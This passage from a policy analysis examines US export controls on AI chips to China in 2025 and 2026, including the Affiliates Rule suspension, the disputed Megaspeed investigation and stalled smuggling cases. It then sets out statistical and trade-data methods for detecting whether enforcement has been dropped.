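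BIS changed two other controls over the same period by publishing rules. The first, the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. The Entity List had previously restricted only the companies named on it, so a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least half. If one listed firm held 30 per cent of a chip buyer and another held 25, suppliers had to treat the buyer as listed.

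Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule, as the Trump administration had promised in a trade deal with China that it announced on 1 November (International Trade Insights, 2025). The suspension took effect on 10 November, and BIS published it two days later as *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027.

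BIS took nine days to turn a diplomatic promise into a legal act. If it had suspended the AI Diffusion Rule the same way in May 2025, someone would have had to decide which paragraphs the notice covered, and might well have spotted the headquarters requirement.

The suspension also protected exporters better than the press release did. A company that sold to an affiliate of a listed firm during the suspension broke no rule, provided no other restriction applied, and a later government could not fine it for the sale. But the bureau set an end date, so suppliers had to plan for the rule's return. In November 2026 it postponed that date by only two months, which left them little time to prepare.

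The second change concerned the H200, an Nvidia chip that is less powerful than the company's newer Blackwell processors but far better than the chips it had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, BIS moved such chips to case-by-case review, under conditions set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For example, exporters had to show that sales to China would not leave American customers short, and they had to send the chips for independent testing in the United States. The administration also demanded a share of the revenue.

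Critics disliked this change at least as much as the handling of the Diffusion Rule. FDD complained that the administration was selling China the same chip model that parts of China's defence industry had requested. But critics could quote the new policy and object to its terms. The policy also contrasted oddly with the headquarters gap. In early 2026 a company sending H200s to Shanghai had to apply for a licence and meet a list of conditions, while one that read the press release literally could have sold the more powerful Blackwell chips to the same customer's Malaysian subsidiary without applying for a licence.

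### Applying the four tests

The AI Diffusion Rule meets all four criteria for a silent reversal. The instruction not to enforce it applied to every exporter, and officials gave it because they disagreed with the rule, not because they lacked staff. They set no date for enforcement to resume, and it never resumed. The text remained in force until 19 November 2026. Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the reversal was as public as this kind can be.

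The reversal was unusual because the rule had not yet begun to affect most of the sales it covered, so non-enforcement prevented a change in the market instead of undoing one. Companies that had spent months preparing to comply ended up worse off than those that had waited. Exporters who saw this may wait longer to prepare for the next rule, particularly one issued in an administration's last days.

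The headquarters requirement is harder to classify. It had governed actual sales for about a year and a half before the press release, so any lapse meant a loss of control over the most powerful chips. The text stayed in force, and the uncertainty covered all overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But if BIS is telling the truth, any lapse was an accident, caused by officials' carelessness about what they had moved into the rule they were abandoning.

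That explanation fits the evidence better than a deliberate concession to Chinese buyers. The bureau had nothing obvious to gain from letting Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy chips that it still restricted in China, and it eventually confirmed the older requirement in writing. The delay is more troubling, because exporters had asked about the problem and BIS did not say when the first questions arrived. If officials learned of it in the summer of 2025 and left it unresolved, they knowingly let the gap continue, even if they had not intended to create it.

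The Affiliates Rule does not count as a silent reversal, because BIS suspended its text openly and named a date for its return. The H200 policy does not count either, because BIS rewrote the published standard. If BIS kept extending the suspension indefinitely, the Affiliates Rule would have as little practical effect as the Diffusion Rule had, but BIS would have to publish each extension.

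## Disputed handling of chip-smuggling investigations, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 BIS agents reportedly paused their work on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that they suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. BIS did not announce the pause, although it did tell the public when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rules on selling such chips to China stayed the same, and BIS kept promising to enforce them. Since November 2026 officials, journalists and senators have argued about why the agents paused and whether other chip cases stalled in the same way.

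### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Department of Justice (2026) published the fullest official account on 17 November, in a joint statement with Commerce. According to the two departments, BIS noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The departments said Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

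Most of the remaining detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the New York Times. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) summarised their account for the technology site The Next Web. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) is a dated chronology that attributes each claim to its source, including a Washington Post report on Singapore's role.

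| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Both departments |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for sales records | Both departments |
| June 2025 | Nvidia bars sales to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officers inspect it | Both departments |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the agents, saying that Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed the contact | Unnamed officials, New York Times |
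| August 2025 | Kessler tells the agents to handle the case "strictly by the book" | Unnamed Commerce official, New York Times |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singapore's government, Washington Post |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at Justice's request | Unnamed sources, New York Times |
| After June 2025, exact date unpublished | Justice takes the lead | Both departments |

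The agents declined to meet Nvidia's lawyer and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case, presumably because a defence lawyer might later argue that political superiors had interfered. It was normal for Nvidia's lawyers to write to the agents, who had asked the company for records three months earlier, but less normal to tell them that their boss had approved the approach. Kessler's reported reply was the right one, but the account of it comes from an official in his own department. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reported in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that Commerce also denied that senior officials had interfered or had told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

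The joint statement leaves the Times account largely unanswered. The departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" but did not identify any, and they neither mentioned nor denied the emails or the pause. Another Taiwanese report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), took the statement to show that the investigation had never stopped. The departments did not say this. They said who was in charge after the June inspection, which is compatible with a pause at Commerce.

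Singapore's complaint is harder to reconcile with a smooth transfer. According to Public Trust Tracker, its government says it asked for help and received "limited information or assistance". BIS agents who had paused their own work could not easily have helped, and prosecutors building a case often withhold evidence from foreign police. But American prosecutors would also have needed Singapore's help, because the company was based there.

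Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 17 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. BIS can list a company without proving a crime. The Financial Times and others reported that Commerce had delayed the listing despite pressure from the Treasury. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen", meaning the decision belonged to Commerce. Three days later President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

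Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold back to avoid alerting a suspect. That reason would have been weak here, because the June 2025 inspection had already alerted Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, so a listing would have mattered mainly for resellers and other suppliers.

Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found none as of 11 November, the joint statement announced none, and Public Trust Tracker listed no charges or court filings on 1 December. The departments have not disclosed the number of chips involved or their value. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to 黃.

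### The allegation that dozens of cases stalled

The dispute widened beyond one company on 3 December 2026, when CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported accusations by unnamed insiders that Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed Commerce's own agents. According to extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, and frustrated agents began sending cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) quotes others who told CBS that cases "just went away".

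Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). CBS had already published similar complaints on 16 November. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos", "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of smuggling.

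These witnesses are unnamed, and at least some of them have left the department, possibly on bad terms. Their claim about the FBI is useful because it can be checked against FBI records, which should show which cases came from Commerce, when, and who sent them. BIS agents can take a case to prosecutors themselves, so they would not normally need the FBI to keep one from being dropped. But an overworked agent might pass a case to a larger agency for innocent reasons, so the records could still be ambiguous.

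Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on the day CBS published its second report. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. In May 2025, while BIS was asking Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, he had told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senators quoted that remark in a March 2026 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published.

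Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by saying that it would find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission supports the view that BIS had plenty to investigate, but Lutnick is the one who can explain how Commerce treated its cases. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

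### Prosecutions and penalties in 2025 and 2026

In the joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments responded to their critics by citing seventeen defendants in six investigations, all charged under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

One of the six was apparently Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. It concerned a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that one defendant faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate ECRA, and another up to ten years for conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country. A third man was awaiting sentencing and faced up to ten years, and the company Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gains.

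In the largest case, prosecutors in New York charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the men is a co-founder of Super Micro who sat on its board. Fortune (2026) described a smaller case that spring, in which a man allegedly told his associates to delete references to China from their paperwork to avoid the government's notice.

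The charges against seventeen defendants do not disprove the CBS account. If agents did take blocked cases to the FBI, some of the Justice Department's prosecutions may have come from cases that Commerce had stopped working on. Stronger evidence against a total halt comes from the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which says that BIS agents co-led the Super Micro investigation. An indictment of that size in March 2026 must have required a good deal of work in 2025, when chip cases had supposedly stopped, so the halt was not total. Dozens of other cases could still have stalled, since six investigations are only a fraction of the number that CBS's sources describe.

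BIS's large fines are even weaker evidence on this point, because they concern other products. Cadence paid a $95 million civil penalty for exporting chip-design software and hardware. Peters also cited a $1.5 million fine on Exyte Management, for failing to prevent transfers within a foreign country to Entity List companies, and the Applied Materials fine, over chip-making equipment. An official who wanted to protect Nvidia's customers would have had no reason to stop any of these cases.

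The Cadence penalty also made up most of the roughly $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in fiscal year 2025. The other 52 of that year's 53 administrative actions brought in about $13 million combined.

In the joint statement, the two departments described an eighteen-fold increase in penalties "over the Biden administration". BIS's own comparison is only with 2024, when penalties were unusually low. BIS's largest stand-alone penalty is still the $300 million fine it imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in April 2023, under President Biden, for sales to Huawei. That fine nearly equals everything BIS collected in 2025, including criminal fines and forfeitures.

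### BIS's staff, money and yearly output

BIS grew for a decade before the disputed cases, from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO. Its annual funding roughly doubled over the same period, rising by $97 million. Sixty per cent of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent that money mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of the technology supply chain, so chip-smuggling investigations gained less than the totals suggest.

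The Trump administration has asked for much more funding. The Bureau of Industry and Security sought $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For fiscal 2027, Commerce requested nearly $152 million for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Those posts would roughly double the enforcement unit. Lutnick told the committee that agents pay for themselves through fines. His claim has some support, since the unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, plus $81 million in forfeitures. Ford (2026), a trade consultant, quotes Kessler as telling Congress that enforcement resources should be "orders of magnitude larger".

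Meanwhile experienced people were leaving. Marine Link reported that in summer 2025 two sources described the bureau as "nearly paralyzed", with staff leaving through buyouts and resignations. A Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, put staff turnover at nearly 20 per cent. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren gave a similar figure, but for job losses across the whole Commerce Department.

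The yearly figures below mix calendar and fiscal years, and some are missing. Warren's letter also asked BIS to hand over its 2024 annual report, which the law requires.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,509 | More than 1,400 | 1,840 |
| Average days to process a licence application | 38 | 60 | 62 |
| New Entity List entries | 465 | – | 142 |
| Indictments | – | 112 | 162 |
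| Civil penalties | At least $300 million | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | – | $6 million | $216 million |

Warren compared the average processing time of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023, while BIS instead compared it with 60 days in 2024. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore happened before Trump returned to office. The bureau did handle fewer applications in 2025, about 30,500, or 20 per cent below its average for 2019 to 2023. The average time may understate the delay because it excludes applications still pending at the end of the year.

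BIS completed more end-use checks in 2025 than in either of the previous two years, but the Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers verify less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (OIG 2026). The inspector general also found that BIS had not overseen those verifications adequately.

The conviction figures cover many kinds of crime. BIS reports that its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025. The list opens with cases from autumn 2024 involving money laundering for Russian firms, guns and drones for Mexico, stolen vehicles, and aircraft parts. An agency could drop every AI chip case and a total like that would change little.

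### Four explanations for the stalled cases

If Commerce's leaders interfered, cases that touched Nvidia should have slowed while other work continued, and agents should have looked for a way around their superiors. Both things happened, if CBS's sources are right, and the continued work on Cadence and Applied Materials fits the first prediction. The Super Micro case does not fit, unless the leaders were protecting only some of Nvidia's customers. In the Megaspeed case, even the unnamed sources say the request to pause came from the Justice Department, not from Lutnick or Kessler. No instruction to stop a case has become public.

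The lawyer's email may still have changed the outcome without anyone at Commerce intending it to. If prosecutors asked for the pause because they feared the contact had compromised the case, then a company interrupted an investigation of its customer by approaching a senior official, even though the official gave the right answer. The sequence of events the Times reported suggests this, but only the prosecutors can say why they asked for the pause.

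A staff shortage would be expected to slow all of the bureau's work, especially new, complicated cases. Licensing was slow and many specialists had left, but agents obtained 45 per cent more indictments in 2025 than in 2024 and carried out more end-use checks. Some of those indictments must have rested on earlier work, so they are weaker evidence of the bureau's health in 2025 than they seem. Miller & Chevalier noted the turnover but also saw a "redoubled focus on enforcement". The shortage could explain why agents gave cases to the FBI, which has far more people, but it does not explain the Megaspeed pause, because the agents had already done the most demanding part, an inspection abroad.

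The joint statement describes something much like a normal handover to prosecutors, in which BIS finds signs of a crime, Justice takes over, and Commerce stands aside so that the two investigations do not interfere with each other. Commerce's pause at Justice's request is consistent with this explanation. The absence of charges after seventeen months does not count against it, since Cadence pleaded guilty four years after its last illegal sale. The explanation fits less well with Singapore's report of little help from the US government, which should have wanted its cooperation, or with Megaspeed staying off the Entity List after it knew it was under suspicion. A handover also cannot explain why agents, according to CBS, went to the FBI out of frustration and not because prosecutors had asked for their cases.

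Diplomacy with China would have led the administration to hold back the measures that Beijing notices and can bargain over. In September 2025 current and former officials said that export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Warren's letter dates the last additions to the Entity List to 9 October 2025, about three weeks before the administration announced its trade deal. It also cites a Reuters report that the administration had held back from listing more than a hundred companies that officials considered security risks. As of late July 2026, BIS had made no further additions.

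Decisions on chip sales also followed the talks. BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and by July the administration had promised to license it. In a letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cite a report that the reversal was part of negotiations over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers depend on China for. In its annual report, BIS lists the restriction as an achievement but does not mention the promise. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China, hours after the Justice Department announced its crackdown on people smuggling the same chips. Senators complained about this in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published.

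Diplomacy explains these decisions better than it explains stalled investigations. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges two months before Trump travelled to China in May 2026, and Operation Gatekeeper and the Applied Materials fine both came after the trade deal. BIS also says it granted only 16 new licences for Entity List companies in the last nine months of 2025, which does not suggest leniency towards Beijing. The explanation is especially hard to apply to Megaspeed, because Bessent led the trade talks with China and his department reportedly wanted the company on the list.

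A mixture of these explanations seems most likely. The Megaspeed transfer looks like an ordinary handover that Nvidia's email may have hastened, and the freeze on the Entity List looks like diplomacy. Neither helps much to explain the dozens of cases that CBS's sources describe. Interference remains the most direct explanation for those cases, but it is also the least documented.

### Whether stalled cases could add up to a reversal

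On present evidence, the handling of Megaspeed was not a silent reversal, because it was one case and another department took it over. The alleged halt to dozens of cases would be one if Commerce's leaders stopped investigations of Nvidia chips as a class, because they would have made a general choice about a rule whose text stayed in force and concealed that choice by denying it. It is unclear how long any halt lasted. CBS's sources place it in 2025, and by March 2026 BIS was claiming credit for the largest chip-smuggling case it had ever worked on.

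The effect on smugglers would also depend on what the FBI did with the cases it received. Expected penalties fall only if the overall chance of punishment falls, so a case that moves from Commerce to the FBI and ends in an indictment deters as well as one that stays at Commerce, but a case the FBI sets aside does not. Prosecutors still have until 2030 to bring charges over sales made in 2025, whereas MITI's delay in the Toshiba Machine affair made it too late to prosecute the sales.

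## How outsiders can detect dropped enforcement

Former officials told CBS that dozens of chip cases stalled in 2025. The Commerce Department denies this, and outsiders cannot see the case files. But every step of enforcement leaves public traces, from an agency's budget to the goods that reach prohibited buyers. Journalists, researchers and foreign ministries can compare these traces, although each can change for innocent reasons and officials can make several of them look better than they are.

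| Step | Public source | Rough lag | What else could move it | How an agency could make it look better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and staff | Budget requests, audits | Up to a year | Inflation, a war that draws agents elsewhere | Request money Congress will not grant, or leave funded posts empty |
| Licence volumes and delays | Annual reports | Six to eighteen months | New products, shutdowns, buyers stocking up | Count only applications it has decided |
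| End-use checks | Annual reports, audits | One to three years | Foreign governments that refuse visits | Visit cooperative buyers |
| New investigations | Court papers, company filings, leaks | Months to years | One huge case that occupies everyone | Open files and leave them idle |
| Penalties and prosecutions | Press releases, court records | Often three to five years after the sale | A single large settlement | Claim other agencies' results, or compare with a weak year |
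| Trade flows | Customs statistics of several countries | One to three months | Lawful data-centre building | Blame lawful trade for any surge |
| Resale prices | Dealers' listings and quotes in China | Days | Lawful supply, Chinese purchasing rules | Very little |
| Chips with barred users | Chinese tenders, loan records, published models | Months to a year or more | Old stock, lawful rental | Decline to confirm the find |

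Agencies produce most of the figures in the upper rows, so they can choose what to count. They don't control Malaysian customs data or server prices in Shenzhen, but those figures also depend on smugglers, buyers and chipmakers, so they are a poor measure of one agency's effort. An outsider learns most when the two kinds of figure conflict, for instance when an agency announces record penalties while smuggled chips become cheaper and easier to find.

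### Money, licences and checks

Budget papers come out earliest and are the least specific. In its request for fiscal 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "significantly increase its support for domestic and overseas enforcement activities". A request records what an administration asked for, and later audits report how many posts Congress funded, but neither figure gives the number of agents at work.

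Funding can appear to rise or fall depending on which budget is measured. The doubling that GAO found was in funding for the whole bureau. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that the enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even after the bureau took on new duties over Russia and AI chips in 2022.

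Licence statistics can show that exporters have stopped taking a rule seriously. Tougher enforcement seems to have raised American licence applications in the 1980s, and weaker enforcement should lower them. If sales of a controlled product to a region climb while applications for that region fall, exporters are probably shipping without licences, unless the agency has added an exemption. Delays in processing applications are harder to interpret, since officials may be strict, short of staff, or holding applications back during a trade negotiation.

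Congress amended ECRA in 2025 to require BIS to report every year to congressional committees on licensing for listed companies and on end-use checks, according to *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025), a client note from the law firm Akin. Outsiders depend on a member of Congress or BIS to publish these reports.

The share of end-use checks with bad results is more informative than the number of checks, which is easy to inflate. The State Department publishes that share for Blue Lantern, its programme for checking arms exports. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If BIS published the same figure for chips, country by country, a rising number of checks with a falling share of bad results would suggest that the extra checks were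 going to easy sites. Better compliance by buyers would produce the same pattern, so outsiders would also need a list of the places visited.

Auditors can go further because they see the agency's files. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had made its visits in China and Hong Kong on time and taken the required steps against likely violators. Few public inquiries come so close to investigating whether officials have dropped a control. An audit of the Russia and Belarus controls a month earlier found weaknesses in end-use checks that undermined BIS's transparency and accountability. BIS accepted four of the earlier audit's six recommendations, according to the summary of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement*.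 An agency's reasons for rejecting a recommendation are worth reading because they put its priorities on record.

### Why penalties come last

Agencies rarely publish how many investigations they open into a given product. They publish penalties, but those reflect decisions made years earlier, as in the Applied Materials and Cadence cases.

An agency that opens six cases a year and takes four years to finish each always has 24 under way. If its leaders told staff in January 2025 to open no more, it would still finish six cases in each of the next four years, and the public would see nothing unusual until 2029, when another administration may be in office. The agency could even look tougher, because agents with no new cases can finish old ones faster. If they cleared the backlog in two years, they would announce twelve cases a year instead of six. Because penalties can come from cases opened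 years earlier, the penalty total that the Bureau of Industry and Security reported for 2025 is weak evidence about the cases its agents opened that year.

Outsiders can learn more from penalties by sorting them by the date of the offence, which charging papers and settlements usually give. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case got servers worth $510 million into China in April and May 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the AI research group Epoch AI. The indictment came in March 2026, so the authorities were investigating the sales within a year. If the date of the latest offence an agency has punished stays the same from year to year, the agency is only finishing old cases.

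Counting penalties can also wrongly suggest that enforcement has been dropped. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to a front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Until then, an outsider counting penalties would have seen no sign of the case.

### An illustration: six cases a year

Agencies close so few cases of any one kind that a year with unusually few may be due to chance. Statisticians often describe such counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ *k*!, where e is about 2.718.

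Suppose an agency normally closes six cases a year. The probability that it closes none in a given year is e^(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, and the probability that it closes exactly one is six times that, about 1.5 per cent. The probability of one or none is therefore about 1.7 per cent, so if nothing had changed, such a year would come about once in 58 years. A journalist who saw one would have good reason to think the rate had dropped.

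The figure is correct only if cases are independent, but one raid can produce charges against several firms. If every investigation led to exactly two cases, the agency would average three investigations a year, and the chance of a year without any would be about 5 per cent. Searching old records also raises the odds of a false alarm, because an agency that never changed its enforcement would still have a 16 per cent chance of at least one such year in ten.

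The test usually misses moderate cuts. If leaders halved the agency's output to three cases a year, it would close one or none in a given year only 20 per cent of the time. Pooling two years of data makes such cuts easier to detect. An agency working normally would close five or fewer cases in two years about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for an agency at half speed.

The low count does not identify the cause, because an order to stop, a wave of resignations or a long shutdown could each lower the average and produce the same count. The 1.7 per cent figure is the probability of so few cases if nothing has changed, not the probability that nothing has changed. Estimating that second probability also requires knowing how often agencies of this kind lose staff or change course.

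### Telling choice from incapacity

An outsider can calculate whether a general shortage of resources is a plausible explanation for a drop in one type of case. Suppose that chip cases normally make up six of the 24 cases an agency closes each year, or a quarter. A general shortage might leave it with one chip case and five others. This would be unremarkable, because the probability of finding one or no chip cases among six is 53 per cent. One chip case alongside seventeen others is much harder to blame on a general shortage, because the probability of one or none among eighteen is about 4 per cent. An outsider should still find out whether the chip specialists left, since that could also explain the drop.

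Outsiders can also look at how an agency handles cases that take little work, such as when a company confesses or a foreign customs office hands over seized servers. Officials who are merely short of staff should welcome these cases, so ignoring them suggests a decision to leave that class of sales alone. An outsider can list the public leads that name a seller and a shipment, and note what the agency did about each within a year or two. A lack of visible action proves little by itself, because prosecutors may have taken the case.

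Adding a company to the Entity List also takes little effort, since BIS needs no conviction. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. That was seventeen months after American officers had inspected the company, and about two weeks after newspapers had reported on the stalled inquiry. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the reason BIS gave, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would be involved in diversion. BIS had presumably suspected this since the inspection, so lack of staff is a poor explanation for the delay. Publicity may have forced the decision, or the Justice Department may have dropped an objection once the investigation became public.

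Leaders can reduce the number of cases without ordering anyone to drop one, for example by requiring a political appointee to approve each subpoena, which slows every investigation that needs subpoenas. Former agents can describe such a change without revealing a case, so it is a good thing for journalists to ask them about.

The best way to tell whether a bureau chose to drop enforcement or lacked the staff for it is to see whether cases recover after it hires more people. If Congress pays for the extra enforcement agents that Commerce has requested, and a staff shortage was the cause, the bureau should open more chip cases once it has trained them. If its other cases increased and chip cases did not, choice would be the more likely explanation. This comparison would take years.

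### Customs records, prices and chips in the wrong place

When goods cross a border, one country records an export and the other an import, and a large gap between the two figures can point to smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. False export declarations in Malaysia would produce this gap. Importers in China have little reason to lie, because selling the chips in these servers is legal there.

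In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 server units, worth RM52.9 million, that were declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). They also seized a shipment worth $12.2 million that was travelling as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together, the two seizures were worth less than 1 per cent of the two-year gap in the trade figures.

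Some of the gap has ordinary causes. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. If a server were built in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore, China would therefore record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. The Chinese total also includes servers with no controlled chips.

Taiwan, where factories assemble many AI servers, publishes monthly export data. Its sales of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year before and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a surge deserves attention but doesn't prove that enforcement has been dropped, since Malaysia was building data centres and buyers had reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. Outsiders who lack time to compile such records can use the import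 explorer described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Chinese black-market prices respond fastest to dropped enforcement. In one sale that Epoch AI lists, about 2,000 H100 chips that would have cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. In another, hardware worth $180 million sold for $230 million. The markup pays smugglers for their effort and risk, so it should shrink if enforcement stops. But it also shrinks when buyers find alternatives. For example, demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen after Washington promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again. Rental prices are another clue. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips cost less to rent in China than in the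 United States, which would be unlikely in a severe shortage.

Chips that turn up with forbidden users are the most concrete evidence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars and used companies without credentials to buy them. Military tenders are another source of evidence. FDD cites a New York Times report that the Chinese armed forces sought Nvidia chips before and after the controls, for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games.

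In late November 2026 Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a server system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, matched the numbers to one it sold to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Reuters had found Chinese central bank records in which companies secured loans with up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it registered at the same site. The data centre was linked to Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

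Once they had the serial numbers, reporters and a manufacturer followed the trail from the Chinese documents to the first buyer within days. Gigabyte said on 30 November that American officials had not contacted it. Three days is too short a time to suggest dropped enforcement, but a year without contact would be evidence of it.

Published AI models contain evidence too. A developer starts training by filling a model with random numbers, and the numbers a chip generates depend on how many processor cores it has. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, to Blackwell chips. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

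The fingerprint does not show where the chips were, and Chinese companies could lawfully rent Blackwell chips abroad when they trained these models. Lawful rental is now a weaker explanation, because a foreign data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence for its chips above a certain level of computing power. Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, and even 500, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, exceed that level.

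### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modelled two routes: smugglers may use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers in third countries, or they may set up real cloud companies that order in bulk and send part of each order on. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many times to produce a spread of totals.

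CNAS compared its smuggling estimate with Chinese dealers' advertisements. A search of three online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips, and sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called that data patchy and probably unreliable. Its median estimate was that smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

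Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, which covers everything up to the end of 2025, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The unit is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, it leaves out memory and software, which also matter a great deal.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
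|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
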